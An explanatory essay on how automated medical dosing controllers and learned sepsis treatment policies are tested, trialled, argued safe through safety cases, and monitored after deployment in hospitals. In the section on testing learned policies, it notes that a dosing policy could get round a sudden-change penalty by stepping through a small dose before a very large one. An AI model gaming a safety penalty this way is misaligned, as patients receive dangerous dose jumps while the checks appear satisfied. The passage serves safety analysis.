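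Snider, Berard and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware-in-Loop Comparison of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers*, used this rig to compare eight fluid controllers: four designs, each with a cautious and an aggressive setting. One design used proportional–integral–derivative control and another used a table of rules. The other two used fuzzy logic, in which a pressure can count as partly "low" and partly "very low", so the dose changes smoothly. All eight aimed for a pressure of 65 mmHg. If the pressure rose more than 5% above that, the simulated clot burst and the bleeding sped up again.

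The team ran four scenarios, each with three versions of the simulated patient. In one, a severe bleed gradually clotted, and seven of the eight controllers kept the pressure within 5 mmHg of the target for more than 75% of the half hour. In another, clotting began to fail after five minutes, and four controllers kept the pressure in that range for less than 20% of the time. Three of those four had done well when the bleed clotted.

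The ranking also depended on which of 13 measures Snider and colleagues used, so they combined the measures into scores for speed, stability and economy. An aggressive fuzzy controller that used both the pressure and its trend had the best average score. They acknowledge that nobody knows the ideal way to bring the pressure back up, so a different weighting might favour another controller.

The Army group later added a module to the rig that imitates the effect of noradrenaline. Berard, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a vasopressor control module for testing hemorrhagic shock resuscitation controllers*, explain that relying on large animal studies for each round of tuning had held development back. The module's motorised valve narrows the tube to raise the pressure, with a delay and overshoot modelled on animal data.

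*Comparison of Controller Logics for Automating Vasopressor Administration* (Lopez, Marrero Bermudez and colleagues, 2026) used the module to compare ten noradrenaline controllers, again with a cautious and an aggressive setting of each design. Each controller had one 30-minute run from each of three starting pressures, while the simulated patient bled at 10 mL a minute. The target was again 65 mmHg. The table compares an aggressive controller that changes the dose in steps with the best controller overall, a cautious fuzzy controller trained on animal data.

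| Starting pressure | Step controller: time within 5 mmHg of target | Step controller: highest overshoot | Trained controller: time within 5 mmHg of target | Trained controller: highest overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 mmHg | 89% | 0.7% | 85% | 0.2% |
| 45 mmHg | 51% | 11% | 91% | 0.5% |
| 55 mmHg | 5% | 21% | 98% | 0.4% |

The step controller was one of the best when the pressure started at 35 mmHg but by far the worst when it started at 55 mmHg, raising it to about 79 mmHg. A team that tested only the lowest starting pressure, which looks like the hardest case, might well have chosen this controller. Each case was run only once, so small differences between the other controllers could be due to chance.

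### The co-treatments missing from the bench

Neither comparison included a second treatment. The fluid controllers gave simulated whole blood but no vasopressor or sedative. The noradrenaline controllers worked without fluid, although fluid is the main treatment for bleeding. Their simulated patient lost 300 mL of blood over the half hour, and a controller scored well if it still held the pressure at 65 mmHg. In a real patient, that steady pressure could hide the blood loss from staff.

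However, three of the five noradrenaline designs drew on measurements from ten pigs that received a constant 10 mL of salt solution a minute along with the drug. The fluid may have caused some of the rise in pressure that followed a higher dose. Hospital records can mislead a learning program in the same way when patients receive more than one treatment at once.

The rig also simplifies the drug's delivery and effects. A small computer calculates how much a given dose should change the pressure and sets the valve to match, so the test would miss a burst of noradrenaline caused by another infusion in the same line. The valve also does not reproduce the drug's effects on heart rate or cardiac output. Lopez and colleagues leave combined fluid and vasopressor treatment, and the influence of anaesthetic drugs, to future work.

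Testing all 80 pairings of the eight fluid controllers and ten noradrenaline controllers, with four half-hour scenarios per pair, would take only 160 hours, or about a week of continuous running. This would be worthwhile because the controllers that perform best in isolation may not make the best pair. The fluid comparison favoured an aggressive controller, while the top three for noradrenaline were all cautious.

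Before relying on such a test, the team would need to show that the rig responds to two simultaneous treatments the way an animal does. For the patient with sepsis, the rig would also have to imitate blood vessels that relax, and a propofol controller would need an artificial brain signal to read.

Animals provide many of the reactions that a loop of water lacks. *In vivo evaluation of an adaptive resuscitation controller* (Snider, Vega and colleagues, 2024) describes the Army group's tests of a fluid controller in anaesthetised pigs. Avital and colleagues point out that a controller designed from human data may perform badly in an animal simply because the species differ. Testing on human volunteers avoids this problem, but researchers cannot ethically make them as ill as the patients the controller is for.

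### Testing learned policies against known hazards

A learned policy that needs 48 variables is hard to connect to an artificial circulation. Researchers can instead run it on past patients' records and look for recommendations that experts consider dangerous. This avoids a weakness of off-policy evaluation, which has to estimate what would have happened to a patient who received the recommended dose.

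Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, tested a policy that, like the AI Clinician, chooses one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers used guide words to identify six hazards in giving vasopressors. They focused on sudden dose changes, which can make blood pressure drop or rise sharply. They defined a sudden change as more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses. For comparison, doctors usually consider any noradrenaline dose above 0.5 to be high.

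| Who chose the doses | Patients with a sudden change, out of 2,160 |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 (3%) |
| Original policy | 756 (35%) |
| Redesigned policy | 170 (8%) |

The original policy had no information on how the dose was changing, so the redesign added the change from the previous dose to its inputs. It also added a penalty during training:

penalty = λ × max(|new dose − previous dose| − 0.75, 0)

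where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Together, the two alterations removed more than three quarters of the sudden changes. An evaluation based only on predicted survival could easily have missed the problem.

The team required sudden changes to be "close to clinician practice". Jia and colleagues consider this requirement met, but 8% is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate. The threshold also misses some dangerous jumps. The policy's five vasopressor levels have typical doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. A jump from zero to the top level is a change of 0.786 and incurs the penalty, but a jump from 0.04 to the top level is a change of 0.746 and does not, although it is almost as dangerous. A policy could therefore improve its score by recommending a small dose before a very large one, and the published rates do not rule this out.

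The redesign deals with five of the 19 possible causes the team listed. Most of the others, such as a kinked line or a nurse's miscalculation, lie outside the policy. The list omits a second infusion entering the same line, which can cause a sudden burst of noradrenaline.

A later study, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), covers more hazards. It tested the AI Clinician on 984,269 decision points from the Boston records, using four scenarios defined by clinical experts. Two of the scenarios use central venous pressure, which doctors measure near the heart as a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

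| Unsafe decision | Decision points where it could arise | How often clinicians made it there |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, with blood pressure below 55 mmHg | 3% | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressor, with blood pressure above 95 | 12% | 2.5% |
| No fluid, with low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | 0.07% | 54% |
| Maximum fluid, with normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 1% | 37% |

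Clinicians made 21,489 of these unsafe decisions, and the AI Clinician made 20,079. The team then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, which they chose by trial and error. The original scoring gave 100 points for survival. The retrained policy made 18,929 unsafe decisions, 12% fewer than the clinicians and 6% fewer than the original policy.

The penalty seemed to make the policy only slightly worse. The policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians, and some fall was inevitable because the new scoring deducts points. But the team measured the improvement on the data used for training, so it may be smaller in new patients.

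The retrained policy still chose an unsafe dose almost 19,000 times, because a penalty discourages a decision without forbidding it. Each scenario is a simple rule about readings and doses, so a bedside monitor could block all of these decisions. However, a strict block would sometimes prevent correct treatment. Festor and colleagues note that doctors deliberately keep blood pressure high in some patients with bleeding around the brain. The records probably also include dying patients whom staff chose not to treat for low blood pressure. For both reasons, the count of unsafe decisions by clinicians is probably too high, which makes it easier for the policy to do better than they did.

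The scenarios cover only the two treatments that the policy controls. If blood pressure drops to 54 mmHg after an increase in propofol, the best response may be to reduce the propofol, which the policy cannot recommend. A clinician who reduced the propofol without giving fluid or a vasopressor would be recorded as making an unsafe decision.

Even a database of this size contains few examples of some hazards. The third scenario could arise at only 661 points. If a policy made no unsafe decision at any of them, that would show at best that its failure rate was below about 1 in 220. The evidence would be weaker if several points came from the same patient, as they may.

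### Simulated wards and silent running

Bench tests and tests on records leave out the nurse, so a team also needs a simulated ward, where staff care for a mannequin while researchers stage events. The 2025 experiment in which 38 doctors judged safe and unsafe sepsis advice worked this way. To test the four pumps, a team could stop the feed, have a doctor order a steroid aloud and then disconnect the network. The team could then check whether the nurse goes to the noradrenaline pump first and whether the handover message makes sense to someone who has just returned from a break.

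A simulated ward can produce a rare combination of events on demand, but only a few people can be tested in it. Even if 20 nurses all take over in time, as many as one in seven nurses overall might fail to do so. Participants also expect something to go wrong, unlike a nurse whose pump has given no trouble for four months. These tests are therefore more useful for finding problems with a design than for showing that it is good. If six of the 20 nurses go to the wrong pump, the designers have enough evidence to change the alarm.

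In silent running, the pump receives live data on a real ward and logs the doses it would give, while staff treat patients as usual. Jia and colleagues include this "silent mode" among the steps that can come before a clinical trial. The log can reveal missing results, mixed-up units and records that still show a feed as running long after a nurse has stopped it. It also shows how often patients fall outside the pump's permitted conditions.

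Silent running shows much less about how the pump's doses affect the patient, because the patient never receives them. Suppose glucose is 12 mmol/L and the pump would raise the insulin from 3 to 5 units an hour, but the nurse leaves it at 3. Glucose stays at 12, so the pump would raise the rate to 7 and then to 9. The log appears to show a dangerous escalation, although the first increase might have been enough if the patient had received it. The developers can restart each calculation from the nurse's actual dose, but this tests only single decisions, not a course of treatment.

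Pumps running silently, calculating doses without delivering them, also cannot interfere with each other. The fluid and propofol controllers could run this way for a year without any sign of their conflict, because neither would change the patient's blood pressure or depth of sedation.

For an advisory system, staff can next see the recommendations without having to follow them. In the workflow that Jia and colleagues propose, the doctor records a dose, sees the policy's recommendation, and then chooses the final dose. Comparing the two doses shows how much the advice influenced the doctor, including when the advice was poor.

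### Trials of closed-loop treatment

A supervised trial is the first test in which the pump doses ill patients while staff work around it. It can expose problems that would not appear in bench tests. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* describes an early system that adjusted phenylephrine, another drug that raises blood pressure. Monitoring failures interrupted automatic control in 7 of 60 patients, mostly because shivering disturbed the measurements.

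Trials of blood pressure controllers have been far too short to detect rare failures. Three of the six that Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues reviewed followed patients in intensive care for a fixed two or four hours. Together, their automated groups had 53 patients and 118 hours of treatment, about five patient-days. *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure* reports that in one of the three, after heart surgery, patients spent 1.4% of the time with low blood pressure under automatic control, compared with 12.5% under standard care, but this trial included only about 40 hours of automatic control.

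Few trials have automated two treatments at once. In a 2021 trial of 38 surgical patients, which both reviews cover, a closed-loop controller adjusted noradrenaline while a separate system managed fluid. Patients in the automated group spent less time with blood pressure below 90% of its usual level. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues describe the fluid system as automated, but the other review calls it decision support, which normally leaves a clinician to act on the advice. If so, the clinician could have noticed if the fluid and noradrenaline were working against each other. Only 19 patients were in the automated group, so even if none had a harmful interaction, the true rate could be as high as about 15%.

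*Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* reports a trial in which one system controlled a sedative, a painkiller and a muscle relaxant. It kept sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation all adequate 87% of the time, compared with 65% under manual control. Adverse events affected 54 of 60 patients in the automated group and all 60 in the manual group. These results are good, but they come from a system whose developers designed the control of all three drugs together, so they are weaker evidence for separate products used at one bedside. The main measure also did not include blood pressure, which propofol tends to lower and fluid tends to raise.

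Using different measurements might reduce that conflict. *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension* (Matsuki, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) describes a fluid controller, designed for a 79-patient trial, that responds to stroke volume and to effective arterial elastance, a measure of the load the arteries place on the heart. Low stroke volume suggests that the patient may need fluid, while low elastance suggests relaxed arteries, which propofol can cause and fluid does not correct. A controller that reads only blood pressure cannot distinguish these cases.

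The largest recent trial tested ventilators. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports on 1,201 patients recruited between October 2020 and June 2025 in seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. Automatic control improved the quality of ventilation, but patients receiving it spent a median of 16.7 of the first 28 days alive and off the ventilator, compared with 16.3 for conventional care, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mortality did not differ either.

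This is a reason for caution in blood pressure trials that measure success by time in the target range, since better control of a measurement may not help the patient. Even a trial this large can also miss rare safety problems. With 602 patients in the automated group, a type of failure that never occurred during the trial could still affect up to about 1 in 200 patients.

Supervision makes failures harder to count. If an investigator stops a dangerous dose, the patient isn't harmed, so counting only injuries as failures would make the dose look like a success. The 3/n calculation should count a dose that would have caused harm as a failure even if someone stopped it. The review of failure modes calls for standard records of failures and overrides, which would make this count possible, though experts would still have to judge which overridden doses were dangerous.

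### Loosening supervision in stages

Some regulators now reduce supervision as experience with a system grows. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. The last column applies the 3/n rule to each stage.

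| Patients | Physician's role | Upper bound on serious errors if reviewers find none by the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | 0.6% |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

An earlier Utah pilot with Doctronic lets an AI system renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If they find no serious errors in these 1,250, the upper bound on the serious error rate is 0.24%. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also limits the risk by excluding new prescriptions, controlled or addictive drugs, and changes to treatment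 plans.

A bound of 0.6% may be acceptable for a cream that can irritate the skin. In an intensive care unit that treats 1,300 patients a year, the same rate for a noradrenaline pump would allow about eight serious errors a year if every patient used one. The bounds also hold only if reviewers recognise every error, but the doctors in the simulated ward let about one unsafe recommendation in six go ahead.

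A hospital could still adapt the idea for the insulin pump. The pump reviews its dose every five minutes, so a nurse could not approve all 288 decisions a day. In the first stage, the nurse might confirm only changes of more than half a unit an hour. The pump could then act alone within narrow limits, and later within wider ones.

The hospital could require a minimum number of feed interruptions, steroid courses and days beside an automatic noradrenaline pump before the insulin pump moves up a stage. The number of patients would be a poor guide. On the unit with 1,300 admissions, 100 patients account for about 450 days, and a combination that occurs on 2% of days would appear on only about nine of them. The hospital would also need a rule for moving back a stage. If it replaced the noradrenaline pump with another company's model, it should resume closer supervision until staff had seen the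 new pair work together, because the insulin pump's earlier record would come from a different set of devices.

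## Writing the safety argument for the combined system

The safety case has to explain why the insulin pump should be considered safe enough and state the manufacturer's assumptions. By the time a hospital considers buying the pump, the manufacturer may have thousands of pages of hazard tables, simulation results and trial reports, and a reviewer could read them all without finding that explanation.

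### An argument about a stopped feed

Engineers often draw a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard diagram language. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its main elements. A goal is a claim, and a strategy explains how smaller claims support a larger one. Context gives the conditions under which a claim applies. A solution is a piece of evidence, such as a test report. An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving it. The notation also has a mark for claims that still lack support.

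Here is a fragment for the insulin pump, in words instead of boxes:

- Claim 1: The insulin pump remains sufficiently safe when a patient's feed stops.
  - Context: The patient is ventilated and tube-fed, the feed pump is a model that can report its status, and a nurse can reach the bed within 15 minutes. "Safe" means that the insulin pump's decisions do not take glucose below 4.0 mmol/L.
  - Claim 1.1: When the feed pump reports a stop, the insulin pump cuts its rate to what the patient needs without feed. Evidence: tests with both pumps connected to a simulated patient.
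  - Claim 1.2: When the signal disappears, the insulin pump acts as if the feed had stopped, and alerts staff. Evidence: tests in which engineers unplugged the network, delayed messages and froze the last reading.
  - Claim 1.3: Staff act on the alert within 15 minutes. Evidence: exercises on a simulated ward, and response times from a supervised trial that included night shifts.
  - Assumption: While the feed pump reports that it is running, the patient is receiving and absorbing the feed.

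Claim 1.2 errs on the safer side because, if the feed is still running, the patient gets too little insulin and glucose rises, which usually leaves staff more time to respond than a fall would.

If the assumption is wrong, the whole argument could fail. When the feeding tube has slipped out of the stomach, the feed pump still reports that it is running. The insulin pump receives no report of a stop and the signal is not lost, so no alert sounds. Every test result under the three smaller claims could be correct while the patient receives 5 units of insulin an hour instead of the 2 needed.

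As an invented example, suppose the signal disappears during 1 in 100 feed stops, the insulin pump then fails to cut its rate 1 time in 100, and staff miss the alert 1 time in 7. If these failures are independent, all three coincide in 1 of every 70,000 feed stops. If 1 interruption in 1,000 is a slipped tube that nobody has noticed, the assumption fails 70 times as often as the three safeguards fail together, so more testing of the safeguards would barely change the risk.

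The manufacturer could add a fourth claim, that the insulin pump cuts its rate whenever glucose falls unexpectedly fast. This protection starts late, because glucose has to fall first, but it does not depend on the feed pump's signal.

### From the whole pump to its learned rule

In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues begin with the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. They divide this into two claims: that the system is safe within its defined operating context, and that it remains sufficiently safe outside that context. The argument about the stopped feed belongs under the first claim, because the pump's domain model includes interruptions to feeding. The argument about an unplanned steroid belongs under the second, because the model excludes unplanned steroids.

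To support the claim about normal operation, developers must show that they have dealt with every hazardous scenario. They write a safe operating concept, which specifies what the pump must and must not do, and trace its requirements down through the design. At each level, a requirement needs direct evidence, a more detailed requirement at the next level, or both. Developers must also show that their design has not introduced new dangers. The feed signal, for example, could freeze on "running" for hours.

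For operation outside the context, they must show that the pump recognises when it is leaving its permitted conditions, that its fallback keeps the patient safe enough, and that transfers of control are safe. In the steroid case, the argument is weakest on whether the pump recognises that it is leaving those conditions.

Hawkins and colleagues also mark where a separate argument must justify confidence in something the main argument uses, such as the list of hazardous scenarios. An argument that the pump handles all 40 listed scenarios gives little assurance if nobody can explain why the list is complete.

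SACE stops before the design of individual components. For a component that uses machine learning, York has a companion method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages:

1. Developers define the component's role and the safety requirements it must meet.
2. They translate those requirements into terms that they can test on a model.
3. They obtain data and justify it as relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
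4. They train the model and record the reasons for their choices.
5. They verify the model on data kept apart from development, with extra examples of difficult cases.
6. They test the model inside the real system and record the assumptions that someone must monitor in use.

The translation in stage 2 can lose part of the original safety requirement. For example, "Do not let glucose fall below 4.0 after a feed stops" might become "when the feed status changes to stopped, recommend no more than the patient's estimated need without feed, in at least 999 of 1,000 test cases". A model could meet the translated requirement with a poor estimate of the patient's need. AMLAS therefore calls for separate evidence that the translation is valid.

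It also assumes that the requirements it starts from are correct. If the hazard analysis missed the glucose in a noradrenaline infusion, a learned rule could pass all six stages and still raise the insulin in response to a contaminated sample.

Manufacturers may not make this link to the wider system. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, went through AMLAS with two makers of healthcare AI, one for reading mammograms and one for predicting unplanned care. Both accepted the idea of starting from the safety of the whole system, but neither explicitly traced its model's requirements back to that system, and both relied mostly on performance figures as evidence of safety. Two companies are a very small sample, although both were willing to have their methods examined.

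AMLAS was built for models that learn from labelled examples before use. When a dosing policy is learned by reinforcement, each dose changes the patient's condition and so affects the next decision, and developers often cannot judge a dose by itself. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, therefore adapt AMLAS to examine sequences of decisions. They replace the fixed datasets with plans for training, internal testing and independent verification, and require any simulator used for training to meet AMLAS's standards for data. Their example is a simulated vehicle that must avoid one obstacle and several unsafe zones, which is very different from treating a patient with sepsis. Paterson and colleagues leave continuous assurance to future work, but the insulin pump would need it because its rule keeps changing.

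### Social and ethical claims

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, place SACE and AMLAS beneath a further layer of claims. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The top claim is that benefits, tolerable remaining risks and tolerable limits on people's autonomy are shared equitably among everyone affected. Beneath it are arguments about doing good, avoiding harm and respecting autonomy, with transparency in support. (A separate branch covers general-purpose models such as large language models, which the pumps in this example do not use.)

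| Method | What it takes in | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical part of the BIG argument | The people affected, and the benefits, risks and constraints for each group | An argument that the distribution is equitable and the trade-offs are justified |
| SACE | A concept of the system and a definition of "sufficiently safe" | A domain model, hazardous scenarios, safety requirements and a safety case for the system |
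| AMLAS | Requirements for the learned component, and descriptions of the component, system and surroundings | Testable requirements, justified data, a verified model and a safety case for the component |

The ethical claims can expose problems that a technical argument would miss. One such claim is that no group bears risk without any benefit. That claim might fail for the patient in the next bed, if their nurse keeps leaving to answer the insulin pump's alerts. Clinicians' autonomy also affects safety directly, because a nurse who feels unable to overrule the pump gives little protection against its mistakes.

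Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into requirements. A hospital could easily write "the risks are shared equitably" at the top of its diagram with no testable claims underneath. Anyone can check a narrower claim, such as "no nurse supervising an autonomous pump has more than one patient", against the rota.

### Why two safe pumps can make an unsafe pair

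The BIG argument can include several system safety cases side by side. Separate cases would not be enough for the fluid and propofol controllers, because Yin and colleagues showed in simulations that each controller can be safe alone while the two together break safety limits.

This could happen even if both manufacturers' safety cases are correct. The case for the fluid controller may apply only while a nurse sets the propofol rate and seldom changes it. The case for the propofol controller may apply only while the fluid rate is steady. When both controllers run automatically, neither condition holds, so neither case supports any claim about the patient.

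Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way to build a safety argument for two devices from their existing safety cases. Each manufacturer guarantees how its device will behave, assuming that conditions around the device stay within stated limits. The two cases can be combined if each device's guarantee satisfies the other's assumptions.

The invented figures from the earlier discussion of fluid and propofol can show how this works. One unit of fluid raises the pressure by 10 mmHg and the sedation index by 4 points. One unit of propofol lowers the index by 10 points and the pressure by 5 mmHg. The manufacturers might offer these guarantees:

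- The propofol controller adds at most 0.4 units, provided that the extra fluid is no more than 1 unit.
- The fluid controller adds at most 1 unit, provided that the extra propofol is no more than 0.4 units.

The extra propofol lowers the pressure by 2 mmHg, and correcting that takes 0.2 units of fluid. The other 0.8 units can raise the pressure by 8 mmHg. The guarantees are therefore compatible as long as the patient needs a rise of no more than 8 mmHg. A rise of 12 mmHg would take 1.5 units of fluid, so the fluid controller would have to break its guarantee or miss its target.

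In a patient whose pressure rises by only 2.5 mmHg for each unit of fluid, the same devices with the same guarantees allow a rise of just 0.5 mmHg. Software components usually pass data to each other directly, but these pumps affect each other through a patient. No manufacturer can guarantee how a patient will respond, so the assumptions have to cover the patient as well as the devices.

The guarantees are also circular, because each depends on the other. If both controllers exceeded their limits at once, each manufacturer could say that the other had broken the agreement. Engineers can avoid this by requiring each controller to keep to its limit at each five-minute step if the other kept to its own at every earlier step. If both start within their limits, neither can be the first to exceed them without breaking its guarantee.

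### Who checks the promises

A manufacturer can test its own guarantee, but it often cannot check whether another company's product satisfies its assumptions. Standards for connected devices help by setting common requirements. A bedside monitor can check some assumptions during treatment, for example by alerting staff when the extra fluid passes 1 unit. Someone still has to judge whether the guarantees fit together for the devices and patients on a particular ward, and the hospital is best placed to do so.

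Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025) provide a precedent for a hospital-side safety case in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, which covers software that helps pathologists find and grade cancer in biopsies. The software already had regulatory approval, but they argue that a manufacturer cannot predict every way hospitals will use it. They mapped the clinical workflow, looked for hazards in it, assessed the risks and then wrote the argument. Three NHS trusts were using the software, but their deployments differed, so the safety case draws on one of them.

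According to Paterson and colleagues, this work revealed hazards that nobody had identified during design. In one, the software correctly reported cancer but marked too little of the tissue on its map. In the University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026), Verrill, who also led the clinical study of the software, calls the study's results "vital evidence" that the NHS can introduce such tools safely. Pumps would be harder to assure, because this software does not treat the patient and a pathologist makes the final diagnosis.

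The manufacturer's case and the hospital's should meet at the assumptions. Whatever the manufacturer assumes about the ward becomes a claim that the hospital must support:

| Insulin pump manufacturer's assumption | Hospital's claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The feed pump reports a stop within one minute | The model on this ward does so | A test of the two products together |
| Someone can give glucose within 15 minutes | Staffing allows for breaks and scans | Response times, including at night |
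| Glucose from other infusions does not reach the blood samples | Noradrenaline comes in saline or enters well away from the sampling site | Pharmacy records and checks of the lines |
| Other controllers change their doses within stated limits | The controllers on this ward keep to those limits | Their manufacturers' guarantees, and joint tests |

For this to work, the hospital needs to see the manufacturer's reasoning. According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service, a hospital in England can ask for the manufacturer's safety case report, including any risk controls the manufacturer has passed on to the hospital. If another company treats its dose limits as confidential, the hospital should mark the last claim in the table as unsupported. It might then leave one of the two controllers under manual control.

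The safety case can also become out of date without anyone at the hospital changing anything. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that an outside supplier may update a model, so that the version in use is no longer the one in the safety case.

### A safety case for an artificial pancreas

Bagheri and colleagues used assume-guarantee reasoning inside a single device, an artificial pancreas for type 1 diabetes. A neural network predicts glucose over the next 30 minutes, and a dosing program uses the predictions to set the insulin. They argue that the doses are safe if the predictions are accurate, and that the predictions are accurate enough.

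They developed only the half about predictions. They simulated 30 virtual patients for 40 days each and removed 10 whose data included impossible negative glucose values. The trained network's root mean square error was 3.03 mg/dL (about 0.17 mmol/L), below their limit of 12 mg/dL.

They then applied formal verification, in which a program searches a whole range of possible inputs for any that would break a stated rule. The rules came from physiology; one was that a large enough meal should push the predicted glucose above a threshold. At first, the network broke every rule they checked. It satisfied some after they narrowed the input ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error. A larger network satisfied some rules that the small one broke, but broke one that the small one satisfied.

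A small average error can hide serious mistakes because dangerous readings are rare. Only 0.11% of the glucose readings in the data were low. If the network were wrong by 20 mg/dL on all of them, its overall error would rise only from 3.03 to about 3.10.

The rules may have contributed to the failures. Bagheri and colleagues expressed the delay before insulin works by requiring that, after a sufficient dose, the first five predictions lie outside the target range and the sixth inside it. Perfectly accurate predictions for someone who stayed in range throughout would break that rule. In their safety case, they accepted the translation from medical requirements into formal rules because the two lists matched exactly, but this does not show that each rule expressed its requirement correctly.

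The safety case left much of the device unexamined. Bagheri and colleagues marked the claim about integrating the network into the device as undeveloped, and assumed that the sensors, the pump and the dosing requirements were adequate. Their data did not cover exercise or elderly patients. The open problems they list include how to maintain a safety case for a system that keeps learning and how to measure confidence in a safety case.

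The safety argument for the insulin pump beside the patient with sepsis would need answers to both questions. It would also need claims about tube feeds, steroids and noradrenaline, because this network's only inputs were glucose, insulin and meals.

### Paperwork and confirmation bias

A team that has to show its pump is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. The engineers who designed the response to a lost feed signal will test that response, but may never consider what happens if a tube slips. A diagram of the safety argument can make the problem worse, because it looks finished once every claim has a test report under it.

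In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that turn into confirmatory paperwork. Habli and colleagues acknowledge the same danger, which a review highlighted after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they harm people's judgement, and that AI developers should concentrate on gathering evidence.

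Feakins and colleagues reply that gathering evidence about risk is what a safety case is for, provided the work starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. Problems arise when a developer writes the argument at the end to justify a release. This is a good answer to the claim that safety cases are misguided in principle, but it is less convincing about practice, because a manufacturer whose sales depend on approval has a reason to write a favourable argument at any stage.

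Independent checking is a more practical defence. AMLAS requires the people who verify a model to work separately from its developers and to choose test data with an "adversarial mindset". A hospital could go further and have someone argue that the insulin pump will harm a patient when feeding stops. Some AI researchers recommend reviewing a "risk case" of this kind alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence has considered and rejected risk cases, and that they were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Neither objection shows that a hostile review would miss the slipped tube.

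There is little evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues, who support them, concede that industries use them because they seem sensible, not because studies have shown that they work. Their effect is hard to measure because industries adopted them after major accidents. Britain's nuclear industry did so in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, the offshore oil industry after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the builders of high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Such accidents change many things at once, so a better safety record afterwards would not show how much the safety cases had contributed.

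For learned dosing, Habli and colleagues cite the redesigned sepsis policy, which recommended far fewer sudden vasopressor changes than the original. AMLAS guided the redesign, but no second team tried to fix the same policy without AMLAS, and anyone who had plotted the doses might have noticed the jumps.

A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could plant known flaws in a simulated set of pumps, give one group of reviewers a safety case and another group the same evidence in an ordinary report, and count how many flaws each group found.

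## Monitoring, regulation and responsibility after deployment

A safety case can pass a hostile review and still be wrong six months later, because the devices, drugs and staff around the insulin pump keep changing. Any of these changes can make one of the manufacturer's assumptions false, even if the pump itself works exactly as before.

### How a safety case expires

Suppose the hospital buys new feed pumps. The old model reported every stop, but the new one reports a stop only when somebody presses the button. When the bag runs empty, it sends nothing, so the insulin pump goes on giving 5 units an hour to a patient who now needs 2. The manufacturer's tests were sound, but they used the old feed pump.

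Some changes involve no device. During a shortage of saline, the pharmacy may dilute noradrenaline in glucose, and the glucose can contaminate the insulin pump's blood samples. A new protocol may require staff to stop the feed for longer before a scan. If the hospital gives each night nurse two patients, staff may no longer reach every bed within the 15 minutes that the safety case allows.

Software updates are harder to judge because the same update can help one hospital and harm another. Jafari Ozoumchelooei's simulations paired fast and slow versions of a fluid controller and a propofol controller. If an update made a slow propofol controller fast, the share of virtual patients who stayed within every safety limit would rise from 60% to 82% at a hospital with a fast fluid controller, but fall from 66% to 34% at a hospital with a slow one. A manufacturer that tested only the propofol controller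 would see a quicker response and conclude that the update was an improvement for both hospitals.

In each case somebody at the hospital, such as a buyer, a pharmacist or whoever writes the rota, knows about the change but may not know that it could affect the insulin pump's safety. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, warn that people miss hazards when nobody is clearly responsible for overseeing a system. They reviewed 22 demonstration projects on autonomous technology, seven of them in health and social care. Only one, on AI in the Welsh ambulance service, had used a method for understanding the wider work system. A hospital that has not described how its ward works will struggle to notice when a change affects safety.

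### A monitoring cycle

A planned change, such as a new pump model, should trigger a review before it happens. To detect gradual changes, the hospital has to decide, for each assumption in the safety case, what to measure, what result would be worrying and who will respond. The thresholds below are invented.

| Assumption | Measure | Threshold | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feed pump's stop signal reaches the insulin pump | Compare the two pumps' logs | Six lost signals in a week | Clinical engineers check the network and contact both manufacturers |
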